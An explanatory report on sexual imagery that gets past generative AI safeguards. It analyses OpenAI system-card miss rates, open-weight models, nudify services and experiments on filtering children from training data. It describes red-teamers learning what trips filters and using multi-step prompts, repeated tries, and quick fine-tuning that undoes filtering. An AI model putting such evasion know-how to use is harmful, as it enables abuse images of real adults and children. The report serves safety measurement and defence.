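# Harms from generative AI that remain after safeguards and moderation

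## What residual harm is and where safeguards act

Generative AI systems produce images and video from a written description or by altering a picture the user supplies. Some people use them to make sexual images of a classmate, a colleague, a celebrity or a child. Developers try to prevent this by filtering the data a model learns from, training the model to refuse, and blocking forbidden requests and results. Social platforms remove what their users report. Residual harm is the harm that still occurs with these safeguards in place.

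Residual harm has three parts. Some forbidden images get through a guarded service, meaning a generator whose operator can check every request and output. Others come from tools that have no safeguards. An image from either source may also stay online long after it is made, because nobody has reported it or the site ignores reports. A company can know quite precisely what share of violations its own filters miss and still know nothing about images from unguarded tools or copies still in circulation.

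The idea of residual harm comes from risk management. Engineers fit seat belts knowing that some passengers will still die in crashes, and those deaths are the residual risk. The International Organization for Standardization defines the term as "risk remaining after risk treatment", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses that definition in its voluntary framework for AI. One chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire because some failures will happen anyway. Under another chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations document the residual risks to a system's buyers and end users, and check that those risks are no greater than they are prepared to accept.

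That scheme fits sexual imagery poorly in some ways. The person in the picture is usually neither a buyer nor a user of the system, though *Framing Risk* does mention "affected individuals and communities". The scheme also counts harm system by system, so harm from a tool with no responsible operator goes uncounted. In *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-generated abuse images of children are illegal in most countries whatever their purpose, which makes it hard to set a tolerable number of them.

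### The images, and why synthetic ones do harm

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. It may be captured with a camera or made on a computer. Synthetic NCII is NCII made or altered with AI. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct, which can include sexualised nudity with no sexual act. AI CSAM is CSAM made or altered with AI.

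Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, use the term NCII only for adults. They note that NCII requires a real, identifiable person who did not consent, whereas CSAM is never consensual and, under some definitions, need not show a real child. This difference matters for filters because software can check an image for nudity and apparent youth but cannot detect consent. There is also no settled rule for how closely a generated face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable.

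Synthetic NCII shows events that never happened, but it harms the people depicted because they are recognisable. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) notes that victims suffer humiliation and degradation whether or not the image is labelled as AI-generated. NIST's profile of generative AI risks, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists declining mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the consequences, and finds that the harm falls disproportionately on women and sexual minorities.

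Offenders also fine-tune models on photographs of a child's past abuse to generate new scenes of the same child, so survivors can appear in new material years after the abuse ended. Extorting children has become easier too, because offenders who once needed a real intimate picture can now make a fake one from an ordinary school photograph.

Harm is harder to establish when the child in an image is wholly invented, because no real child was abused to make it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such images are protected speech unless they are obscene. But they can still hinder police, who search a huge volume of files for children who are in danger now and must also examine convincing fakes. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that assesses abuse images and gets them taken down, often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim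 in it, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026). Offenders also claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. There is weaker support for the argument that synthetic material feeds demand and leads some viewers to commit contact offences. Research has found a link between the material and these offences, but the link does not establish which causes which.

### One photograph and nine points of control

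Two documents from 2024 set out what companies can do about these harms. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human began convening AI companies in July 2023, which led to their *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Its principles fall under three headings: develop (clean the training data, stress-test the model, mark its output), deploy (guard the service, host models responsibly) and maintain (keep abusive models and services off platforms and out of search results). Thorn lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies that have committed to them. NIST's report on synthetic content describes each technical measure and its limits.

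All Tech Is Human and NIST both allow for some harm remaining after safeguards are applied. All Tech Is Human said the recommended measures aim to make misuse "less likely". NIST concluded that no technique is a comprehensive solution and suggested defence in depth for cases that need high accuracy. Defence in depth is a series of safeguard layers in which a later layer may catch what an earlier one missed.

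Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph of herself, fully clothed, and a former classmate saves it, intending to turn it into a nude. The controls relevant to this plan begin long before the classmate saves the photograph.

Safeguards begin with training data. Developers can skip websites known for abuse material, run classifiers over what they collect, and use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Some material still gets through. LAION-5B's builders tried to remove explicit and harmful content from this very large and widely used collection of captioned images, but researchers later found CSAM in it. A cleaner dataset might not have helped in this woman's case, because image models can combine features that never appear together in their training data. Kale and colleagues trained a model on pictures of blond people and pictures of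 people in glasses, with no overlap, and it produced blond people in glasses. A model trained on images of consenting adults naked and other adults dressed may be able to combine the two in the same way. Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. To protect adults in the same way, a developer would have to remove the sexual content itself, and NIST warns that large-scale filtering can lower overall image quality.

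The next stage is model training, when a developer can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to refuse sexual requests. Developers also red-team the system, which means they try to make it produce forbidden output so they can find its weaknesses before others do.

The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. If it keeps them, it can also choose which features to switch on. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it admitted users by invitation, blocked video uploads and restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

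Now the classmate opens a guarded service and types a request. The service first checks the prompt, using either a list of banned words or a classifier that judges the whole sentence. Word lists are crude because many banned words also have innocent uses. The service also checks the uploaded photograph. Hash matching only detects known abuse images, so it won't flag a holiday snapshot. A rule restricting whose likeness can be used can work instead. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in to the use of their own likeness, so the company did not have to guess at consent from a picture.

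If the request gets this far, the model produces an image and an output check examines it before the classmate sees it. At this stage, OpenAI used CSAM classifiers and a second model trained to reason about the company's content rules. Such filters tend to do best on plain nudity, and companies publish little about how they train them. Account enforcement supplements all three checks. The operator looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, penalises or bans the user, and reports suspected CSAM to the authorities.

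Suppose the image is generated anyway and the classmate posts it. The next safeguard is platform detection, which is weak for this kind of picture. A hash database covers only images that someone has already confirmed as abusive, and this one is an hour old. A nudity classifier may well flag it, but on a site that allows adult nudity, the flag doesn't show that the image is abusive. The woman, or someone who knows her, then has to find the image and report it to the platform, which in Britain and the United States now has a legal duty to act. Once moderators confirm the report, they can add the image's hash, a digital fingerprint, to a shared database, and participating sites can then block re-uploads. "Perceptual" hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture looks the same, catch edited copies more reliably than simple hashes, which fail after the slightest edit. Neither kind can block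 copies on private phones or on sites outside the scheme.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Mai and colleagues distinguish between a tool, which the user runs and configures directly, and a service, which someone else manages and the user reaches through an app or website. Publishing the weights lets people build tools that the developer cannot see, so much of the chain of safeguards no longer applies.

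| Point of control | Who runs it | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Developer | Still shapes the model, but users can train a copy on what the developer left out |
| Model training | Developer | Refusals ship with the model; further training easily reverses them |
| Release decision | Developer | Used up; nobody can recall the copies |
| Prompt check | Service operator | Gone, or an optional part the user can remove |
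| Input-image check | Service operator | Gone |
| Output check | Service operator | Gone, or an optional part the user can remove |
| Account enforcement | Service operator | Gone, as there is no account |
| Platform detection | Social platforms, hosts | Remains |
| Report and removal | Victims, hotlines, platforms | Remains |

The rows marked "gone" describe someone running the model on their own computer. A company that builds a service on an open-weight model can put every check back or leave them all out, and some businesses leave them out on purpose. A nudify service is an app, website or bot marketed for turning ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. According to Kale and colleagues, the makers of such apps use openly released models and tune them for this purpose. The woman's classmate would face no prompt check on such a service.

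How much of the harm comes from openly released models is uncertain, but the limited evidence suggests a substantial share. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced nudification material from one online community to the models that produced it. A single family of openly released models accounted for 42.4% of the images, and a single openly released video model accounted for 66.5% of the videos. This community may not be representative, because people who gather to swap such material may prefer tools they can modify. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put general-purpose open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a company that withholds a capability may delay its wider availability by only months.

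### Recall, precision and prevalence

Suppose a service with safeguards receives 100,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them would produce a forbidden image. Prevalence, the share of all items or people that are affected, is 0.1% among these requests. The service's checks stop 96 of the 100, about the rate that OpenAI published for adult sexual content in Sora 2. Recall, the share of truly violating items that a check catches, is therefore 96%. The checks miss the other 4%, so four images get out.

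If the checks also block 2% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 1,998, the service has blocked 2,094 requests in all, of which only 96 were violations. Precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, is a little under 5%. Precision this low is normal when violations are rare, and it is the reason operators don't just make the filters stricter. Catching each additional violation may mean blocking many more harmless requests.

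The same four images can look alarming or trivial depending on the denominator. They are 4% of the attempts at abuse, but about one in 24,000 of the images the service delivered that day. A developer's test usually measures the first rate and a sample of public output measures the second, so the two results can differ by a factor of a thousand without contradicting each other. Neither rate gives the number of victims. If attempts rise tenfold and recall stays at 96%, forty images get out instead of four.

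The miss rates of separate layers can be multiplied only if their failures are unrelated. Two checks that each miss 10% will together miss 1% in that case, but the full 10% if both miss the same images. Recall also doesn't account for people trying again after a failed attempt. If a system misses 4%, ten independent tries have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting through at least once. Real tries are not independent, since a user learns from each refusal and the operator may close the account after the third.

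### Why sexual imagery is the best place to look

Sexual imagery is the best measured of the misuses that get past safeguards, which also include fraud and propaganda. Images can be counted, hotlines assess files one by one, US platforms must report the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of, and victims can describe what happened to them in surveys. Kale and colleagues describe AI CSAM as an "immediate, quantifiable marginal risk", where "marginal" means the harm beyond what people could already do without AI.

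Legal restrictions leave one large gap in the measurement. In the United States, it is illegal to generate CSAM even to test a safeguard. According to Kale and colleagues, hotlines may hold the images but may not test whether a model can make them; companies have the models but generally may not hold the images; and law enforcement may do both but often lacks the money or expertise. Britain passed legislation in 2026 to allow authorised testers, but the scheme is not yet running. Developers therefore either test stand-ins, such as whether a model will draw adult nudity and whether it will draw realistic children, or do not test at all. The results OpenAI published for Sora 2 have two rows for adult sexual content and none for sexual content involving minors.

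## Developers' own tests of how much gets past their safeguards

Only the developer of a model can test its safeguards by sending it forbidden requests, letting it generate the images, and recording what each filter would have done with them. OpenAI publishes results from such tests in its system cards, which describe the risks and safeguards of new models. The cards for its image and video generators contain enough numbers to calculate how often forbidden images got through and to judge how much of that result is noise, which is much of it for sexual content.

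### Two filters that miss some of the same images

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator launched in April 2026, has the clearest figures on how separate filters work together. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that violate its policies in every category it tracks, including sexual content and violence. In the model's standard mode, these prompts yielded 3,112 images. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus of its judgments was that 685 images (22.0%) violated policy.

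The company then checked which of the 685 its safeguards would have stopped. The prompt layer judges the request, and the image layer examines any uploaded picture and the finished image. The image layer caught 598 of the violating images and the prompt layer caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. The full breakdown follows by subtraction:

| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
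| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Adding 598 and 529 would count the 469 images that both layers caught twice, so the formula for combined recall takes them off once:

Combined recall = (caught by image layer + caught by prompt layer − caught by both) ÷ all violating images

= (598 + 529 − 469) ÷ 685 = 96.1%

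The share missed, meaning the violating images that every layer lets through as a share of all violating images, is the remaining 3.9%.

OpenAI also reported a "safe output" rate of 99.1% from the same test as the 96.1%. This is the share of all 3,112 images that either broke no rule or would have been stopped. Most of them (2,427) broke no rule, even though the prompts were designed to produce forbidden images, so the rate would have been 78.0% with both filters switched off. The 99.1% is a fair measure of how often hostile prompts failed to get a forbidden image to the user (they succeeded 0.87% of the time), but the 3.9% of rule-breaking images that the filters missed is a better measure of the filters themselves.

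How much did the second filter help? The image layer missed 87 of 685 and the prompt layer missed 156 of 685. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of images missed by both would be

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20.

The actual number was 27, so the layers tended to miss the same images. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed.

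The excess of seven images is suggestive but not conclusive. By a standard chi-squared test, a departure at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if the layers were unrelated. One possible explanation for the excess is that some images are hard for any filter to catch because neither the request nor the result is blatant. Another is that both layers are weak in the same policy categories, which would make their misses overlap in the pooled total even if they were unrelated within each category. OpenAI did not break this test down by category, so readers cannot distinguish between these explanations or tell whether the 27 images were mostly sexual, mostly violent or something else.

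An earlier test, of OpenAI's first public video generator, gave a more lopsided result. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the input checks stopped 97.25% of roughly 200 violating samples of nudity and suggestive content, and that the input and output checks together stopped 97.59%. The output checks therefore stopped perhaps one of the five or six samples that got past the input checks. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that a second layer will catch most of what the first one missed. OpenAI said it tightened its thresholds after the test and moderated uploads showing people more strictly.

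### Thinking mode: the same headline, weaker detection

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture where it can. The first run of the test prompts produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran them all again, for 6,944 images in all.

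| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share missed | 27 images (3.9%) | 58 images (12.5%) |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Going by the bottom row, thinking mode is very slightly safer. Yet the filters missed more than three times as large a share of the violating images. The two results fit together because the rate of forbidden images on the screen is a product:

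Rate shown = share of images that violate × share missed

The combined rate is 0.87% in standard mode (22.0% × 3.9%) and 0.84% in thinking mode (6.7% × 12.5%). The two rates are close because the model produced harmful output less often in thinking mode, which offset the filters catching a smaller share of it.

The gap in detection between standard mode and thinking mode is probably not due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well) is about 2.7% to 5.7% for standard mode and about 9.8% to 15.8% for thinking mode. The second interval should be wider, because repeated runs of one prompt give less information than new prompts would, but the gap is large enough that chance would probably still not explain it.

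OpenAI argues that thinking mode improves safety in a different way, by producing fewer violating images to begin with. That seems right, if incomplete, and it may also explain the poor detection. If the model already handles blatant requests safely, the violating images that remain will be subtler and harder for any filter to catch. Detection would then be worse even though the filters were no weaker than before. The card has no data that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

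The distinction matters to anyone relying on the system, because thinking mode depends more on the model itself to avoid producing images that violate policy. Suppose someone finds a way to make it as compliant as standard mode, so that 22% of its images violate policy, and the filters still miss 12.5% of those. The share of violating images shown to users would rise from 0.84% to about 2.75%. This estimate is probably too high, since the additional images would include blatant ones that the filters catch easily. But the safe output rate of 99.2% doesn't reveal this risk, and a reader who saw only that figure would see no difference between the two modes.

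### One, two and four images

The April test pooled all categories. The most recent of these results for sexual content alone are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts as a baseline. Each prompt could result in a safe image, a block, or a violating image that the user would have seen.

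| Outcome for sexual prompts | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Violating image shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |

The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst in the bottom row may reflect a difference of only three prompts. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but the smallest set that reproduces all nine percentages has 193, of which Sunburst failed on one, Flare on two and Images 2.0 on four. This is an inference, and a multiple such as 386 prompts would also fit.

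With 193 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 2.9% for Sunburst, 0.1% to 3.7% for Flare, and 0.6% to 5.2% for Images 2.0. These intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so the three models could easily have the same true rate, or Sunburst could be better by far more than a factor of four.

OpenAI tested for statistical significance with McNemar's test, which suits comparisons of two models on the same prompts. The test excludes prompts on which both models had the same outcome, then checks whether the remaining prompts favour one model more often than chance would explain. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the rate of violating images shown, for sexual content or any other category.

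If the set had 193 prompts, no improvement in sexual content could have been statistically significant, because Images 2.0 failed on only four. Even if Sunburst had failed on none, there would be a one in eight chance of all four differing prompts favouring the same model when the two were equally safe. Reaching the usual threshold of one in twenty would take at least six differing prompts. By a standard sample-size calculation, OpenAI would need roughly 800 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the failure rate from 2.07% to 0.52%. The test therefore gives no evidence that the new models are worse on sexual content, and very little that they are better.

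Across all categories, between 75% and 79% of the prompts ended in a safe image, but for sexual prompts the figure was between 10% and 15%. Nearly all the protection against sexual images came from blocking. On the inferred counts, the share missed was only about 0.6% for Sunburst, 1.2% for Flare and 2.3% for Images 2.0. For OpenAI's category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the same calculation gives between 20% and 26%. These shares may be too low, since the blocked column could include requests that OpenAI stopped before drawing and that would have led to a harmless image. Even so, the contrast suggests that OpenAI's filters are far better at recognising sexual content than help with crime.

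Wrongdoing was also the category in which Sunburst and Flare showed violating images most often, for 2.86% and 3.27% of prompts, against 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI noted that such "minor regressions" are not statistically significant, and neither are the improvements elsewhere. The rate for hate was 0.36% for all three models. In the other categories, the new models' rates ranged from 0% to 2.54%. Over the whole test, Sunburst showed violating images for 1.09% of prompts and Flare for 1.41%, against 1.64% for Images 2.0.

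In April, OpenAI's results for the same model in standard mode implied a rate of 0.87%, about half that baseline figure. The rate did not necessarily double over the summer. OpenAI may have used different prompts, graded more strictly or changed the safeguards around the older model. In a card for one of its text models, OpenAI warned that scores from separate cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. For images, the company has said that it moved from matching outputs against a list of banned content to judging the risk of real harm, which changes what counts as a failure. A trend drawn from the headline numbers in successive cards would therefore partly reflect changes in the test.

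### Zero failures, repeated tries and four billion images a week

Both new models scored 0.00% on extremism. The percentages for that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system that fails fairly often could still pass all 39. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is 7.7% for 39 prompts. To support a claim that fewer than one hostile prompt in 10,000 succeeds, a developer would need to test about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

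Such low rates matter because users can try again. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At Sunburst's measured rate of 0.52% for sexual prompts, someone who tries ten times has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards at least once, and someone who tries a hundred times has a 41% chance. At the 2.07% rate measured for Images 2.0, those chances are 19% and 88%.

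Independence is a strong assumption, and it could overstate or understate a user's chance of getting past the safeguards, because failures may cluster on particular prompts. In the extreme case, one prompt in 193 produces a forbidden image every time and the other 192 never do, however often a user repeats them. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in its thinking-mode test, so it has data on how far failures cluster, but it published only the pooled total.

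People also learn from repeated attempts. Before the launch of the first Sora, outside red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI reported that over many attempts they worked out what tended to trigger the safeguards, and that by working in several steps they produced content no single prompt could. Single-prompt tests don't measure either effect. Bans limit repeated attempts, but the cards that report single-prompt tests give no figures on how quickly bans happen, so the formula is best read as an illustration of how fast small chances add up.

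Volume has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools in September, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the number at 4 billion by November. The 0.52% applies only to prompts written to get sexual images, and almost all real requests are for something else, so multiplying it by 4 billion would not give the number of forbidden images made each week.

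The calculation also needs the share of real requests that seek such images, which OpenAI's cards do not give. If it were one in 100,000, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, of which about 210 would succeed at Sunburst's measured rate and about 830 at the rate for Images 2.0. The Sunburst figure could be anywhere from about five to more than 1,100 across the confidence interval for its rate, and that range leaves out any uncertainty about the share of hostile requests, which is assumed here. Growth from 3 to 4 billion images would increase the total by a third unless the filters improved or the mix of requests changed.

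### What the grader, the prompts and the missing traffic leave out

All these figures also depend on the grader, because a violating image that it fails to recognise is counted as safe and left out of the 685. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes random errors, but not errors the grader makes consistently. The filters may make the same errors, since the image layer is also a model that reasons about OpenAI's rules.

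If the grader overlooked 5% of the truly violating images in the standard-mode test, and the filters missed all of those, then 63 of about 721 violating images got through, and the share missed would be 8.7% instead of 3.9%. If the grader instead wrongly flagged ten harmless images that the filters had let through, only 17 of the 27 misses were real. When there are only dozens of failures or fewer, a few grading mistakes can change the result considerably. Human reviewers could at least estimate the grader's miss rate by checking a sample of the images that passed, but OpenAI's image cards from April and September contain no such estimate.

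The prompts are a fixed set, and OpenAI says its findings apply to that set and to the safeguards as configured at the time. A fixed set is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to what people will try next month. Developers may also tune their filters to the test. For Sora 2, OpenAI took its test prompts from red-teaming and also used insights from red-teaming to adjust its prompt filters and thresholds. If the same findings were used for both, the filters had already been adjusted for weaknesses the test was meant to measure. Outsiders who test the live product with their own prompts avoid this problem.

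None of the tests samples real traffic, as OpenAI states in the cards for both image models. OpenAI also mentions that it has expanded its monitoring of the live service, but the cards contain no results from it. Those results would be more informative about residual harm than another round of adversarial prompts. Having people grade a random sample of delivered images would show how common violations are, though the sample would have to be very large to find anything so rare.

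### Real people and harmless requests

The rate most relevant to victims of synthetic NCII, the one for sexual images of an identifiable person, is hard to find. The Images 2.5 results put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to persuade the model to break its rules, and requests that involve uploaded images. The new models showed violating images for 1.64% and 1.53% of these prompts. A separate rate for cases where someone uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude cannot be calculated from these figures.

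Sora 2's card comes closer. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does what it is asked, so the test measured the filters without the model's own refusals. This is another reason not to compare the results with those for Images 2.0. The filters missed 3.96% of adult sexual content that did not use a real person's likeness and 1.60% of content that did. The lower figure makes sense because OpenAI applies further classifiers to videos of real people, including some meant to prevent non-consensual nudity. But the company did not say how many prompts it used in either category, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

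Sora 2's card also reports how often the filters blocked harmless requests, which the two image cards don't. The filters wrongly blocked 3.8% of benign test items in the category without likeness and 2.4% in the category with likeness. Recall means little without this false positive rate, since a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall. When OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 blocked more violating images than its predecessor in some category, readers can't tell whether the filter got better at distinguishing violating images from harmless ones or just blocked more images overall.

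The four cards with published figures each leave out something different:

| | Sora (December 2024) | Sora 2 (September 2025) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of violating items | About 200 per category | Not given | 685 and 464 | Not given |
| Separate result for sexual content | Yes | Yes, with and without likeness | No | Yes |
| Results by layer | Input checks and total | No | Yes | No |
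| Harmless requests blocked | Only for the age classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Only a test of the age classifier | No | No | No |

A single card that combined the strengths of all four would answer most of the questions raised so far. It would give the number of sexual prompts, each layer's results on them, a separate row for real people and the rate of false blocks. OpenAI has published each of these at some point, so they can be measured and are not too sensitive to print. Images 2.6, released in November 2026, has its own system card, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety evaluations among its contents. The rates for Images 2.5 may not apply to this newer model.

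Readers also cannot assume that OpenAI's rates hold for other developers. Google, Meta, xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok), Midjourney and Black Forest Labs all make image generators with their own training data, content rules and filters. A 4% miss rate at one company is not evidence of a similar rate at another, even when both describe their safeguards in the same words. Such a rate is even less informative about open-weight models.

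### Children: a test of the age classifier

Because the US bans generating CSAM for tests, the only figures in these cards that relate to children come from a stand-in, a classifier OpenAI built for the first Sora to predict whether an image shows someone under 18. The system rejected requests to animate an uploaded picture of a child, and it applied much stricter limits on sexual and violent content when a text prompt referred to a child.

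OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. It correctly flagged 1,555 of 1,589 images of realistic children and missed 34, a recall of 97.9%. It also wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 images of realistic adults, 7 of 965 of fictitious adults, and 323 of 1,050 of fictitious children, such as cartoons, which OpenAI's policy allowed if they were not sexual. Precision was 81%, and nearly nine in ten of the false flags were images of fictitious children. The accuracy percentages printed for the two groups of adults appear to be swapped, so the counts given here are safer to rely on.

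The 34 missed children matter most for residual harm, because the system would have handled their pictures under the rules for adults. The general nudity filters, which stopped about 97.6% of violating samples in the separate test, would still have applied, so the system would not necessarily have produced sexual images of them. The two rates can't simply be multiplied, because the classifiers may miss the same images. OpenAI also acknowledged that age-prediction models can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the age of people from some groups. It did not report the classifier's results by race, so the average of 97.9% may hide higher miss rates for some groups of children.

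The later image cards mention several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" but include no results. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) did publish a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare move in a field with very little transparency. The classifier classifies existing images, so its results don't measure how often a generator would produce new CSAM.

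## Laboratory experiments on safeguards built in during training

OpenAI's miss rates measure checks that run outside the model. Without those checks, as on a home copy of an open-weight model, the only protection is what training put into the model or kept out of it. Developers have four main options. They can remove abuse images and sexual content from the training data, keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, edit a finished model so that it no longer draws a given concept, or train it to refuse a forbidden request or draw something harmless instead. Academic researchers can test these methods without a company's help because they can train or alter small models themselves and substitute a harmless concept for the illegal one.

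### What the clean-up of LAION-5B changed

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in August 2022, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned images on the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers checked files against hashes of known child sexual abuse images, searched for images that closely resembled the matches, and ran classifiers. They found 3,226 suspected abuse images in the dataset, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

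That is roughly one suspected item per 1.7 million images. The true number was probably higher, since hash matching can't recognise new images. The count can't show how much so few images affected what Stable Diffusion could generate, but training on pictures of a child's abuse wrongs that child whatever the effect on the model.

LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), after working with the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. The clean-up removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The news site The Decoder reported that LAION cautioned that many of these links were probably dead already, so the number is an upper limit. About 5.5 billion image-text pairs remain.

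The new version of the dataset did not change models already trained on the old one. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". At about the same time, Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Developers who scan their data before training, as Amazon does, avoid this problem for the images they recognise.

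### Why a model can draw what it never saw

An image generator would still be able to produce new abuse images even if every existing one were removed from its training data, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. Kale and colleagues' model, for example, combined blond hair and glasses.

This is possible because a generator learns how each word changes an image, rather than storing finished pictures and looking them up. It uses much of the same computation to draw glasses on any wearer. No dataset could include every combination of concepts. Just 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, most of which appear in no training image. A model that could only reproduce combinations it had seen would fail on many ordinary requests, so developers can't remove the ability to combine concepts without ruining the product.

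CSAM combines two concepts, a minor and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, conclude that a filter must remove at least one of them from the training data, and that removing either also removes the abuse images. An earlier team went further and removed all images of people. It could not get its model to draw a person, but few customers would want such a model. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children, partly because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Their approach is close to what Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend for datasets that contain adult sexual content, and nobody had previously tested whether it works.

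### A harmless stand-in: children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues could not legally test whether a filtered model could generate CSAM, so they tested whether it could draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual conduct because they change how a person looks and stayed in the training data on adults, as adult sexual content would.

The researchers first had to find the pictures of children, and tried more than 20 automatic methods that used the image, the caption or both. The best caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in a sample of images of people, but it also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child. On CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million captioned images, this filter discarded 27.2% of the images to remove most of the roughly 7% that showed children. A filter this good would miss more than eight million pictures of children in a commercial dataset of two billion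 images with the same share of children.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on CC3M and on LAION-Face, a collection of 34.3 million images with human faces. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and one on the filtered set, keeping everything else about training the same. Paid raters judged whether the images the models generated showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

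| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of child images the filter caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child images left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries for a 95% chance of success, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
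| Average apparent age, filtered model after further training | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

Needing twelve tries for a 95% chance of success means that a single try worked 22% to 24% of the time, by the formula for repeated attempts, and needing nine means 28% to 31%. The filter made success less likely, but anyone with a few spare minutes could still finish the task.

The filter appears more effective in the rows on age. The children drawn by filtered models looked, on average, seven or eight years older than those drawn by unfiltered ones. A sexual image of a 15-year-old would still be a crime, but someone seeking images of young children would have found the filtered model much less useful than the number of tries suggests. Some successes may also be doubtful, because the researchers counted an image if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child in glasses, and it is hard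 to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

Further training, which took less than an hour, undid most of the effect of filtering. The filtered CC3M model then needed one more try than the unfiltered version, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra tries. The children that the filtered models generated still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

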